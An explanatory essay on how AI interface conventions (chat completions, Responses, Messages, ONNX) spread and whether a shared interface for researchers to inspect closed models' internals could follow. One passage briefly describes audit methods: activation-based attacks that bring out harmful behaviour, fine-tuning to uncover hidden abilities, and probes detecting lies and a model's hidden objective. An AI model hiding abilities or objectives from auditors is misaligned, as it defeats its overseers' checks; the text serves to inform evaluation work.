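# How shared interfaces spread in the AI industry, and whether access to model internals could follow

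## What an interface standard is and what access to model internals means

A software interface is the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. Three such conventions became common in the AI industry, though no formal standards body wrote them. ONNX is a file format for moving trained models between programs. OpenAI's chat completions API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send text to a language model and receive text back. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data.

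Nothing comparable has spread for researchers who want to study what happens inside a closed model, which is one whose developer keeps the weights unpublished and lets outsiders use it only through a hosted service. It is unclear whether a shared interface for that purpose could come from the market, an agreement among companies, or law, and which developer would have to move first. Few people have explicitly argued for any of these answers for model internals, so much of the argument rests on the history of other interfaces and the economics of standards.

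### One request and its response

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's format, gives a small example. A program sends a request that names a model, gpt-6.2-astra, and supplies one message with two fields, a role ("user") and a content ("Say hello in one sentence."). It receives a structured object containing an identifier, the model's name, a list of "choices" whose only entry contains the reply ("Hello! How can I assist you today?"), the reason the model stopped writing, and a count of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The prompt took 19 tokens and the reply 10. The programmer can count on finding the reply in the same place every time.

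That reference page is a specification. It defines the field names, the permitted values and what they mean. OpenAI's servers run an implementation, which is software that follows the specification. Other companies can write their own implementations. Langdock, which also supplies access to language models, tells customers that its request and response format is the same as OpenAI's, so they can keep using OpenAI's Python library and point it at Langdock's address. A conformance test, which checks whether an implementation follows the specification, can show whether the match is exact.

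A de facto standard is a convention that most of an industry follows although no formal standards body has adopted it. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted through its own procedure. A specification that a consortium of companies jointly writes or governs, often under a foundation, falls somewhere between the two.

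### Why an industry settles on one form

Economists explain why users converge on a single convention mainly by network effects, the gain each user gets when others use the same thing. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, distinguish direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each one is more useful when more people own one. Indirect effects work through complementary products, as when a format's many users attract people to write tools for it, and the tools attract more users. Switching costs then make the convention hard to leave, because a firm that has built on one format must rewrite and retest its software to move to another. Companies with many existing users tend to favour designs that keep those costs high, while newcomers push to lower them.

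Agreement can be hard even when everyone wants it. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a game between two firms, each of which prefers its own design. If they choose different designs, each earns B. If they choose the same design, each earns C, and the firm whose design won earns an extra D. As long as C is larger than B, agreement on either design is stable, since neither firm gains by switching alone. When D is close to zero, the firms can settle the matter in a meeting. When D is large, for example because one firm has patents in its design or a head start in building it, each firm fights for its own design.

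Compatibility can also be vertical or horizontal. A platform is vertically open when independent firms can supply add-ons without the platform owner's permission, as happened when US regulators' Carterfone decision opened the telephone network to other companies' modems and answering machines. It is horizontally open when rival systems can use the same add-ons. A shared interface to model internals would need both kinds of openness, so that outsiders could attach their research tools to one developer's model and use the same tools on another's.

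### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways in which an industry gets there.

In a standards contest, rivals race for early adopters, each hoping that network effects will lead the rest of the market to adopt its standard. The contest can be quick, but it can also leave the losers' customers with useless equipment. Fear of that makes buyers wait, as apparently happened with 56K modems in the years before the two camps accepted a compromise protocol.

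Negotiation takes place in standard-setting organisations, from ISO down to small consortia. They work by consensus and usually cannot force anyone to adopt the result. Negotiation tends to produce better engineering than a contest between rival designs, but with long delays. Farrell and Simcoe report an earlier model by Farrell and Garth Saloner, which predicts that committees reach agreement more often than contests but take longer. Starting early, before companies have committed to rival designs, reduces deadlock. But companies have little reason to contribute before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories. Research on model internals appears to be in much the same situation.

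A dominant party can set a standard by deciding it alone. AT&T set the rules for connecting to its telephone network, and Walmart pushed radio-frequency tags towards one specification by committing to it as a customer. Governments can also play this role, as when the US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the switch from analogue to digital television. Decision by fiat avoids deadlock, but the quality of the outcome depends on who is in charge. For governments, Farrell and Simcoe list the hazards as lack of expertise, capture by the regulated industry and lock-in to the chosen design. In this scheme, a leading developer publishing its own interface and a legislature imposing one are the same route, although they are very different politically.

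Finally, everyone can keep their own system and rely on adapters, software that translates one interface into another. Nobody has to switch or agree in advance, but the translation is often imperfect, and an unwilling party can block it. Nintendo stopped Atari's converter by asserting intellectual property in a chip inside each game cartridge. Adapters work worst when they connect add-ons to a platform. Many observers blame device drivers, which translate between operating systems and other firms' hardware, for more system failures than any other cause.

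These routes mix in practice, and a contest may end in a committee. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study of about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, which attributed 44 percent to consortia, 36 percent to accredited standards bodies and 20 percent to individual companies. Those shares count every standard equally, regardless of importance, and the two economists concede that there is very little evidence on why a given technology takes one route over another. The theory describes the options reasonably well but does not predict which one an industry will choose.

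### What a language model computes

A language model contains a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training and which stay the same for every prompt. When a prompt comes in, software splits it into tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers and runs those lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the result to the next. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers, which differ from prompt to prompt, are called activations.

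After the last layer the model has one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of *p*ᵢ. A token with a probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a token with a one percent chance about −4.6. A sampling rule then picks a token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is finished.

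The chat completions format already gives access to this outermost part of the computation, but it has no field for anything deeper. A user can request the log-probability of each token in the reply, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, though OpenAI warns that support for parameters varies by model.

To compute gradients, a researcher chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from some target, and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses these gradients to adjust the weights, but a researcher can compute them without changing the model. The same method gives gradients with respect to activations or the numbers that represent the input.

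### What outsiders could test

"Model internals" usually means a model's weights, activations and gradients. An internals-access interface would be a shared way for outside researchers to read or change activations, and perhaps compute gradients, without receiving the weights.

Reading activations lets a researcher train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some property of what the model is doing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied how much the auditor could see, starting with the reply text, then adding word probabilities, then hidden layers from the output inward. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output made the crucial difference. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent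 from the probe's training data. In an audit of 1,500 small classifiers, access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access did. The value of access to internals therefore depends a lot on what the auditor wants to know.

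Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether they cause a behaviour. A probe can show that a layer contains information, such as whether a statement is true, but the model may not use that information. In an ablation, the researcher sets some of the model's activations to zero, or to their average value, and checks whether the behaviour changes. In path patching, the researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

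Gradients show which parts of an input or a network an output depends on, and they guide the search for attacks. Some attacks change activations directly and bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had not revealed.

Researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples they supply, to test what it could do without its refusals or whether it has been hiding an ability. With a custom loss function, they can also choose what the training rewards. Simple fine-tuning is the most familiar of these kinds of access because some developers have offered it through their commercial APIs for years.

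The best-known argument for deeper access comes from an auditing exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team restricted to the API did not. This suggests that access to internals helps, but the successful team also had the training data, so the result cannot be credited to internals alone. In a separate comparison they cite, deception probes that used the model's internals only weakly outperformed methods that did not.

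### Access levels and the research API

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They relate these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate".

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | Time | Proposed match in the EU code |
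|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs, including written reasoning; test versions from during training and versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the safety filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
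| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, and full access to the safety filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The middle row doesn't fully match Charnock and colleagues' general taxonomy, which counts a view of activations as grey-box access. In the table, activations appear only at AL3, so a developer could fully meet AL2 without exposing any. Writers also define the labels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights themselves in white-box access, but an internals-access interface would withhold them.

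Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Since then, the companies have turned their attention to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given access to a developer from within. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a developer give them employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed up four in November, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers well short of what GovAI recommends.

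The idea of a dedicated interface for researchers is older. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 14 used models that the researchers or their employers had built and nine used open-source models. None relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build "research APIs" that would provide more information about each model, return logits, offer a choice of sampling methods, keep old versions available, allow fine-tuning, and include families of related models that differ in size or training.

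They deliberately left out reading and changing internals because internals are sensitive and the methods for using them were immature. Internals are still sensitive. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the approximate weights. Immaturity is now a weaker reason. One of their interviewees said in 2023 that no interpretability technique was computationally practical on the largest models, but academic groups now train probes on models with 70 billion parameters.

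They also point out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it runs on, or ablate part of a model without knowing the original values. An interface could therefore run the researcher's code on the developer's machines and return only the result. Their interviewees disagreed about how much protection this gives, because even a restricted interface may reveal the number and size of a model's components.

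### Permission and form

People debating "access" tend to conflate permission with form. Permission covers whether a developer lets a particular outsider look inside a model, and on what terms. Form covers how a request identifies a layer, how it specifies an operation such as setting certain values to zero, and how the returned numbers are formatted.

Permission to access a model's internals and a standard interface for doing so can each exist without the other. An embedded evaluator may have permission to inspect a model with the developer's in-house tools, but code written for those tools may be useless at another company. NNsight, an open-source library for reading and changing activations, gives researchers an interface they can use on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, without the agreement of any closed developer. Charnock and colleagues' access levels deal with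 permission, since they list what an evaluator may do but don't specify how a program would request it. The same is true of Bucknall and Trager's suggestions about who should get access, which include tiers of trust, a board independent of the company's own research, and possibly a third-party organisation between developers and researchers.

The distinction limits what we can learn from older interfaces. Permission was hardly an issue for chat completions, because OpenAI was selling the access that the format described. A developer asked to expose activations may prefer to expose nothing. The two-firm game does not include that option, because both players must choose a design. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to frontier systems as still dependent on the developer's discretion. Network effects may make a form of access spread once some developers offer it, but it is much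 less clear that they give the first developer a reason to offer it.

The form of an interface might still have some influence on whether developers grant access. Charnock and colleagues observe that setting up outside access takes staff time that companies may not have, and that common standards would spare both sides some of the negotiating. If this work is a large part of why companies are reluctant, a ready-made interface would make it easier for them to agree. If they mainly fear losing the weights or trade secrets, a common format would help little unless it also controlled what leaves their servers.

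## The market view and the OpenAI chat completions format

The market view relies on two of the four routes to compatibility, the standards contest and the adapter. A company publishes a useful interface, customers write software for it, and rivals copy it because copying is easier than persuading those customers to rewrite their code. This process doesn't require companies to meet or governments to pass a law.

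Some simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a rival wants to win *N* customers whose programs use the leader's format, and each customer would have to spend *s* on rewriting and retesting to leave it. A rival that insists on its own format has to compensate them with a lower price or a better model, at a total cost of about *N* × *s*. A rival that copies the format pays *k* once for software that translates requests, however many customers turn up. Copying pays when

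*k* < *N* × *s*

Since *k* barely changes while *N* grows with the leader's success, a popular format attracts more copies even if it isn't especially good. Each copy also gives customers another supplier to fall back on, which makes the format safer to build on and raises *N* for the next rival.

In the trade press, Neowin's *Google makes it easier for developers to switch to Gemini from OpenAI* offered a version of this explanation in November 2024. It took the copying as a sign that OpenAI had become a standard among developers, whom rivals hoped to attract by making it easy to switch. Applying the argument to model internals is an inference from this history, so it matters exactly what the rivals copied and left out.

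### How the format works

OpenAI released its first interface to its language models, the Completions API, in 2020, according to VentureBeat. A program sent it a block of text and got back a continuation. Chat Completions instead takes a list of messages, each labelled with a role. OpenAI's software still turns the list into a single stream of tokens before the model reads it, according to the launch announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. The format was easier to copy because programmers never have to handle that stream, so suppliers whose models expect different layouts can all accept the same list.

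A "system" or "developer" message holds standing instructions from the application's developer. "User" messages hold what the person typed, "assistant" messages hold the model's earlier replies, and "tool" messages hold results from outside software. The model has no memory of earlier requests, so if someone asks for the capital of France and then types "And its population?", the program has to send the first question and its answer along with the new one.

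The request also carries settings. `temperature` and `top_p` control how randomly the model picks each token, `max_completion_tokens` caps the length, and `stop` lists strings that end the reply. Setting `n` above 1 produces several replies to the same messages, which is why the response contains a list of "choices" even when there is only one. If `stream` is on, the server sends the reply in fragments as the model produces it. Each fragment has a "delta" that holds only the new text, and the program joins these pieces of text together.

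Tool calls take an extra round trip. Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, a guide to using Gemini models through OpenAI's libraries, gives a typical example. A program describes a function called `get_weather`, which needs a location and accepts a temperature unit, and sends this description with a question about Chicago. The model can reply with the function's name and a set of arguments instead of text. The program then looks up the weather, adds the result to the list of messages as a "tool" message with the call's identifier, and sends everything back so that the model can write an answer. Much agent software consists of this loop, repeated many times.

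A customer can move a program from OpenAI to Google by changing only three lines. They change the base URL, the address where the library sends requests, to point to Google's servers. They also replace the key, which identifies them for billing, with one from Google, and change the model name to a Gemini one.

### From one supplier to many

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, recorded the launch of gpt-3.5-turbo on 1 March 2023. OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand tokens for the model, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, and said early testers had switched with only small changes to their prompts. The first customers included Snapchat, with 750 million monthly users, and Shopify's shopping app, with 100 million. They wanted a cheap and capable model, and to use it they had to write code for its format.

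Developers of inference servers, the programs that run open-weight models on a customer's own machines, copied the format early. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, included an OpenAI-compatible server at its release in June 2023, less than four months after the format's launch. A small open-source project could hardly have persuaded application developers to support its own format, but by accepting OpenAI's it could work with programs they had already written.

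Companies with their own frontier models followed later. On 4 November 2024 Elon Musk's xAI announced an API that worked with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs, suppliers' libraries for programmers), and it offered $25 of free credit a month until the end of the year. Google opened its endpoint four days later, which Kilpatrick (2024) announced in *Gemini is now accessible from the OpenAI Library*. Google had added similar support to its Vertex AI cloud platform some months before. Kilpatrick was also a named author on OpenAI's launch post 20 months earlier.

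Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint first supported chat completions and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Google's guide now also covers images, audio, batch jobs and a video endpoint modelled on the one for OpenAI's Sora. Anthropic runs a compatibility endpoint too. By March 2025, Willison (2025) was describing Chat Completions in *OpenAI API* as an ad-hoc standard that others had widely cloned, and OpenAI itself was calling it an industry standard.

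### What the rivals gained and what they kept

The endpoint gave Google access to developers who already had working OpenAI code. Kilpatrick's announcement advised developers who weren't already using OpenAI's libraries to call the Gemini API directly, and the current guide repeats the advice. Techzine's *Switch from OpenAI to Google Gemini can be done with three lines* likewise presented the endpoint as a way to make switching more attractive.

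Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* more bluntly describes the endpoint as mainly a way to test and compare models, and says it is not a long-term or production-ready solution for most uses. Developers who want PDF processing, citations, prompt caching or the full set of thinking features have to use Anthropic's own API. Prompt caching lets a supplier reuse its work on a repeated stretch of text, so losing it can be expensive for an application that sends the same long instructions thousands of times a day.

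Both companies therefore copied an interface to make it easy for new customers to switch to them, then gave them a reason to rewrite their code for a private one. Each combines a newcomer's strategy of lowering switching costs with an established firm's strategy of raising them.

OpenAI lost some of its hold on customers, but tool makers had good reason to support its format first.

### Why copying was lawful enough to be routine

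Copying an interface used to carry a serious legal risk. Oracle, which had bought the company that created the Java programming language, sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code" into its Android phone software. Declaring code names each function and specifies how other programs call it. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions but kept the names so that Java programmers could use what they already knew. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that this was fair use, a defence that allows some copying of protected work without permission.

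Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that declaring code is bound up with ideas that copyright doesn't protect, such as how to organise a set of tasks. Google had copied 0.4 percent of the Java API's 2.86 million lines and used them to build a new kind of platform. On market harm, the Court found that Java's original owner had been poorly placed to succeed in smartphones. It also held that much of the code's value came from the time programmers had spent learning it. That is roughly the *s* in the inequality above, and the Court was reluctant to let the copyright owner control it.

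The ruling has limits. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright can cover declaring code, and fair use depends on the facts of each case. A rival model supplier has a weaker case than Google had in one respect, because it competes directly for OpenAI's customers, whereas Android ran on phones and Java's main market was desktops and servers. But it copies much less, mainly field names and the structure of a request, and US copyright law excludes methods of operation. The decision doesn't cover patents, contracts or trade secrets, and it has no force outside the United States. The EU's highest court had reached a similar practical result in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), holding that copyright does not protect a program's functionality or the format of its data files.

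OpenAI has shown little interest in testing these limits. It publishes its Python library under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a rival can tell customers to install it. But the freedom to copy an interface doesn't give anyone a right to what is behind it. Google didn't need access to Oracle's implementing code, and a company that copies the chat completions format learns nothing about GPT-6's internals.

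### Where the copies fall short

Copies of the format are less exact than a three-line change suggests. Anthropic lists 25 simple request fields and ignores 15 of them, mostly without returning an error. OpenAI's own models have also moved away from the format. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts Chat Completions requests but does not support several familiar settings.

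| Field | What it is for | Anthropic's compatibility endpoint | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| `temperature` | Randomness of the reply | Accepts 0 to 1 and caps anything higher | No custom values |
| `top_p` | Limits the choice to likelier tokens | Supported | No custom values |
| `logprobs` | Returns token log-probabilities | Ignored | Not supported |
| `tools` | Describes functions the model may call | Supported, but without a guarantee that arguments fit the schema | Only through the newer Responses API |
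| `reasoning_effort` | How much the model reasons before it answers | Ignored | Supported, except for the level "none" |

Most of the fields that Anthropic ignores are mundane, but ignoring them without warning can mislead users. A tester who sets `seed` to make results repeatable won't get repeatable results or be told why. The `response_format` field, which a program uses to request structured data, also has no effect, so the program may get ordinary prose back. Anthropic's API accepts only one system message, at the start of a conversation, so the endpoint moves any later ones to the top and joins them together. If a tester adds a system message halfway through a conversation telling the model to start answering in French, Claude receives that instruction before the first question. Someone comparing two suppliers with identical code may therefore be testing their models with different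 settings or instructions.

Even supported fields can mean different things. Google translates OpenAI's `reasoning_effort` into its own settings, so the same value can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models. For the Gemini 2.5 models, both "minimal" and "low" become a budget of 1,024 tokens, while "high" becomes 24,576. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" and "low" both become a level called "low".

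Suppliers have handled newer features by adding their own extensions. OpenAI's Python library has a parameter called `extra_body` for fields the library doesn't recognise. Google uses it for a block of Gemini settings, including one that requests a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic uses it to turn on thinking, but the OpenAI library doesn't return the thinking. A program that depends on either extension still looks like standard chat completions code but is no longer portable.

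Nobody was responsible for testing whether competitors' copies conformed to OpenAI's format. OpenAI had no reason to certify them, and each competitor listed its deviations in its own documentation, if at all. Defenders of the market view can reasonably reply that customers who badly need a missing field can complain or switch to the supplier's own API. Plain text and basic tool calls do work across a wide range of suppliers. But suppliers have tended to drop fields that show something of how a model reached its answer, such as log-probabilities and reasoning, or move them into private extensions. Researchers who want access to internals would be asking for much more of this kind of information.

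### OpenAI moves to the Responses API

OpenAI introduced a successor, the Responses API, on 11 March 2025. Chat Completions had become awkward for models that reason and call several tools before they reply, because it packs everything into one message. Responses instead returns a list of "items", each with a type such as message, function call or reasoning. In the side-by-side example in OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, Chat Completions returns a single message, while Responses returns a similar message and a separate reasoning item with no visible content.

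The server can also store the conversation, so a program can send only the new question and the identifier of the previous response, although OpenAI still charges for the earlier text. Storing the conversation lets the model carry its reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, this improved results on SWE-bench, a coding test, by 3 percent with the same prompt and setup, and made use of cached text 40 to 80 percent better.

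Chat Completions still works. OpenAI says it remains supported but recommends Responses for new projects, and Microsoft tells its Azure customers the same. But the scope of Chat Completions is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through Responses. OpenAI has also built newer functions only for Responses, including one that lets a program send corrections while the model is still working and another that checks agents' work for signs of misalignment. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, dropped Chat Completions in February 2026. Any supplier that wants its models to work directly in Codex now has to copy the Responses interface.

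This shows a weakness in the simple arithmetic, which treats the cost *k* as a one-off. A supplier that copies the leader's interface has to copy it again when the leader changes it, and has no vote on the change. The supplier also may not know which interface to follow, because in September and October 2026 OpenAI also released an Agents API and a Decisions API, each with its own endpoint.

A leading company's backing does not guarantee that an interface will last, either. OpenAI launched the Assistants API in late 2023 to manage conversations and tools on its servers, then shut it down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Chat Completions is better protected because vLLM and other servers have copied it, and they would keep working if OpenAI closed its own endpoint.

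### Open Responses and a shared specification

In January 2026 OpenAI and a group of partners published Open Responses, a specification based on the Responses API that any supplier can implement. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) describes its aim as letting developers switch between proprietary and open models without rewriting their integration code. Willison (2026) had hoped for a specification of Chat Completions because so many products had already cloned it, but accepted that the newer Responses API suits models that produce reasoning traces.

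Open Responses' *Specification* addresses some of the old format's defects. A supplier may add its own item types but must prefix their names with its own, as in `openai:web_search_call`, so programmers can see which parts are portable. A program that doesn't recognise an added streaming event must be able to ignore it and still reconstruct the reply. An API complies if it implements the whole specification, with or without additions.

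The specification has three optional fields for reasoning: one for the raw text, one for a summary, and one for an encrypted version that a program can store and send back but cannot read. Each supplier decides whether to disclose its model's reasoning, and can comply fully while showing the customer none of it.

Open Responses now also has a conformance test, *Acceptance Tests*, which anyone can run against an endpoint from a browser. The features covered by its ten checks include basic replies, streaming, tool calls and image input. The checks mostly compare the structure of a response with the published schema. Willison wants a comprehensive test suite that works in any programming language, and he regards these tests as a subset of one.

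On 21 October 2026 Open Responses adopted its *Technical Charter* (2026), which places the project under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. A steering committee, initially made up of the project's maintainers, decides technical questions, and each member has one vote. The charter opens participation to everyone regardless of competitive interests, but it doesn't limit how many committee members may work for one company. The next day the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a Linux Foundation fund that also hosts the Model Context Protocol, announced that OpenAI had contributed the project to it. The committee was formed after others had imitated OpenAI's interface, and under the specification it is to consider features for standardisation once they have gained broad adoption among frontier models.

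Open Responses lists Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Hugging Face, vLLM and Ollama among its backers. Anthropic and Google are not listed, but their models are still available in the format. In *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, Jones describes how Databricks offers Claude and Gemini through an Open Responses endpoint by translating each request into Anthropic's or Google's own format. Jones, a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, acknowledges that the translation may lose information and asks users to report where it does.

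Formal standardisation has barely begun. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), an Internet-Draft, treats the Responses API as a de facto standard and proposes extensions for routing requests among suppliers and controlling who may send them. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so the document carries no IETF endorsement.

### Rivals copy Anthropic too

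Other companies now imitate Anthropic's format as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic's interface, the Messages API, also takes a list of messages but handles some details, such as system instructions, differently. xAI supported Anthropic's SDK alongside OpenAI's as early as November 2024. LiteLLM's */v1/messages* describes an adapter that lets a program written for Messages call every supplier LiteLLM supports, including OpenAI and Google.

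The reason is much the same as it was for chat completions. In its handbook on running AI models, Modular recommends an Anthropic-compatible endpoint to teams that have already built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or related tools, when rewriting them would take more work than running a compatible server. The copies also have similar gaps. Many open-weight models can't handle the images and documents that Anthropic accepts, and a compatible server may ignore or reject requests for caching and extended thinking.

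By late 2026, Chat Completions remained the most widely cloned format, Responses had OpenAI's newest features and a specification under a foundation, and Messages had a following among users of Anthropic's agents. This fits the market view if it predicts only that suppliers will copy whatever their prospective customers already use, but it counts against a stronger version that predicts the market will settle on a single format. Adapters have made several formats tolerable, so nobody has had to choose one. For research on internals, a comparable result would be a few incompatible interfaces, with some detail lost in translation between them.

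### What made imitation work

These interfaces had paying customers before other companies copied them. Google's and Anthropic's guides are both for people who already have OpenAI code, and Modular's advice is for teams with Anthropic code. By the inequality, a rival has little reason to copy an interface when *N* is small. A few hundred academics who study activations are worth far less to a supplier than the shopping and messaging apps that adopted chat completions in its first week.

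OpenAI also made the format public from the start. Its launch post included a complete working request, and at about the same time the company stopped reviewing customers' applications before they went live. Anyone with an API key could send requests to the real server and compare its answers with those of a copy. Rival engineers could learn how the interface behaved without negotiating with OpenAI or agreeing to any contract beyond the ordinary terms of service.

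Suppliers could also adopt the format without revealing any secrets. Where it had a field for something more sensitive than text, they could leave that field empty and still attract customers. This wouldn't work for an interface to model internals, because researchers would have no use for an endpoint that silently ignored their requests for activations.

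## The consortium view and ONNX

OpenAI's rivals copied a format they had no part in designing, and when OpenAI moved to a new one, they had to decide whether to follow. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on a specification before any of them dominates the market. On the consortium view, they have good reason to, because fragmentation hurts each of them and a neutral specification wouldn't give a rival control of the market.

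Suppose developers train models in five programs, and customers want to run them on ten kinds of chip. If every pairing needs its own translator, the industry has to write and maintain 5 × 10 = 50 of them. With a common format, each program needs one translator into it and each chip needs one out of it, or 15 in all. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) call the first pattern pairwise mappings and the second a common intermediary. Similarly, ten outside research groups working with five AI developers could need 50 separate technical set-ups, compared with 15 if everyone used one interface.

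### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) is the classic comparison of these two ways to reach a common standard. In its committee model, firms negotiate before any of them makes an irrevocable choice, while in its market model, a firm commits to its own design without negotiating and hopes the others will follow. The committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it outperformed the market even after accounting for the value of speed.

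Putting invented numbers on the two-firm game shows where the market goes wrong. Different designs earn each firm 1, a shared design earns each of them 3, and the winner gets 2 more. Every month, each firm decides whether to commit to its own design for good. If only one commits, the other follows, and they earn 5 and 3. If both commit in the same month, they are stuck with 1 each. When waiting costs nothing, a firm that simply waits will eventually earn 3 by following. If its rival commits with probability *p*, committing is exactly as good as waiting when

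5(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 3

which gives *p* = 1/2. If both firms behave this way, exactly one of them commits in half of all months and both commit in a quarter, so one contest in three ends in incompatible designs.

In a committee, neither firm builds anything until one gives way, which prevents the clash. But each firm can gain 2 by outlasting the other, so the talks take a long time. A bigger prize for the winner causes more clashes in the market and longer delays in the committee.

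Farrell and Saloner also modelled a hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can still commit on their own. In the model, these unilateral moves improved the committee's results. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) found that a neutral outsider can also help by breaking deadlocks, even without knowing which proposal is best, and that reducing each firm's stake in its own proposal shortens the delay.

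These results assume that every firm would rather have a common design than none. This assumption is most plausible when the standard covers something firms need but don't sell. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise whatever complements their own technology and to leave room for differences where they have an advantage. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) fits this description well.

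### A model as a graph of operators

An ONNX file describes a trained model as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and the edges between nodes carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The file also holds the model's weights, which ONNX calls initializers. The file lists each node after the nodes whose results it needs, so a program can run them in order.

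This only works if everyone agrees on what each operation does. ONNX therefore defines a list of standard operators, more than 180 according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which presents software for proving that an output came from a particular model. The definitions change as new kinds of model appear, and ONNX's developers publish them in numbered operator sets. Each file includes the number of the set it uses, so that other programs can apply the right version of each definition. Jajal and colleagues counted 18 sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. The current set is number 28, according to ONNX's *API Reference*. The structure of the file has a separate version number.

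An exporter, or converter, translates a model from the framework it was trained in into an ONNX file, and a runtime loads the file and carries out the model's operations. A prominent runtime is ONNX Runtime, which Microsoft released as open source in 2018.

### One layer from PyTorch to a web browser

A layer might multiply two inputs by the weights 0.5 and −0.25, add the products to 0.1, and pass the sum through the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the layer returns σ(0.1), or about 0.525.

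PyTorch was the most popular framework among the engineers Jajal and colleagues surveyed. To export this layer from PyTorch, a programmer calls an export function and gives it the model and a sample input. The exporter uses them to capture the sequence of operations. Each dimension of the data keeps its size from the sample unless the programmer marks it as variable. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, the sample has 97 rows, but the programmer labels that dimension "batch_size" so that the exported model will accept any number of rows.

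Next, the exporter replaces each PyTorch operation with its ONNX equivalent. The layer becomes two nodes. Gemm multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the 0.1, and Sigmoid applies the sigmoid function to the result. Some operations need more than one ONNX operator. PyTorch's function for finding the largest number in each row also returns that number's position, so the exporter uses both ReduceMax and ArgMax. Some converters then merge or remove nodes to speed up the graph, write the file and check it against the specification.

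The computer that receives the file doesn't need PyTorch. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes how a team converted Delphi-2M, a model trained on people's medical histories, from PyTorch to ONNX and ran it in a web browser. They used a version of ONNX Runtime built for browsers, which does the whole computation on the user's machine. The two-node layer could run in a browser the same way, and it should return 0.525.

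### When an operator is missing

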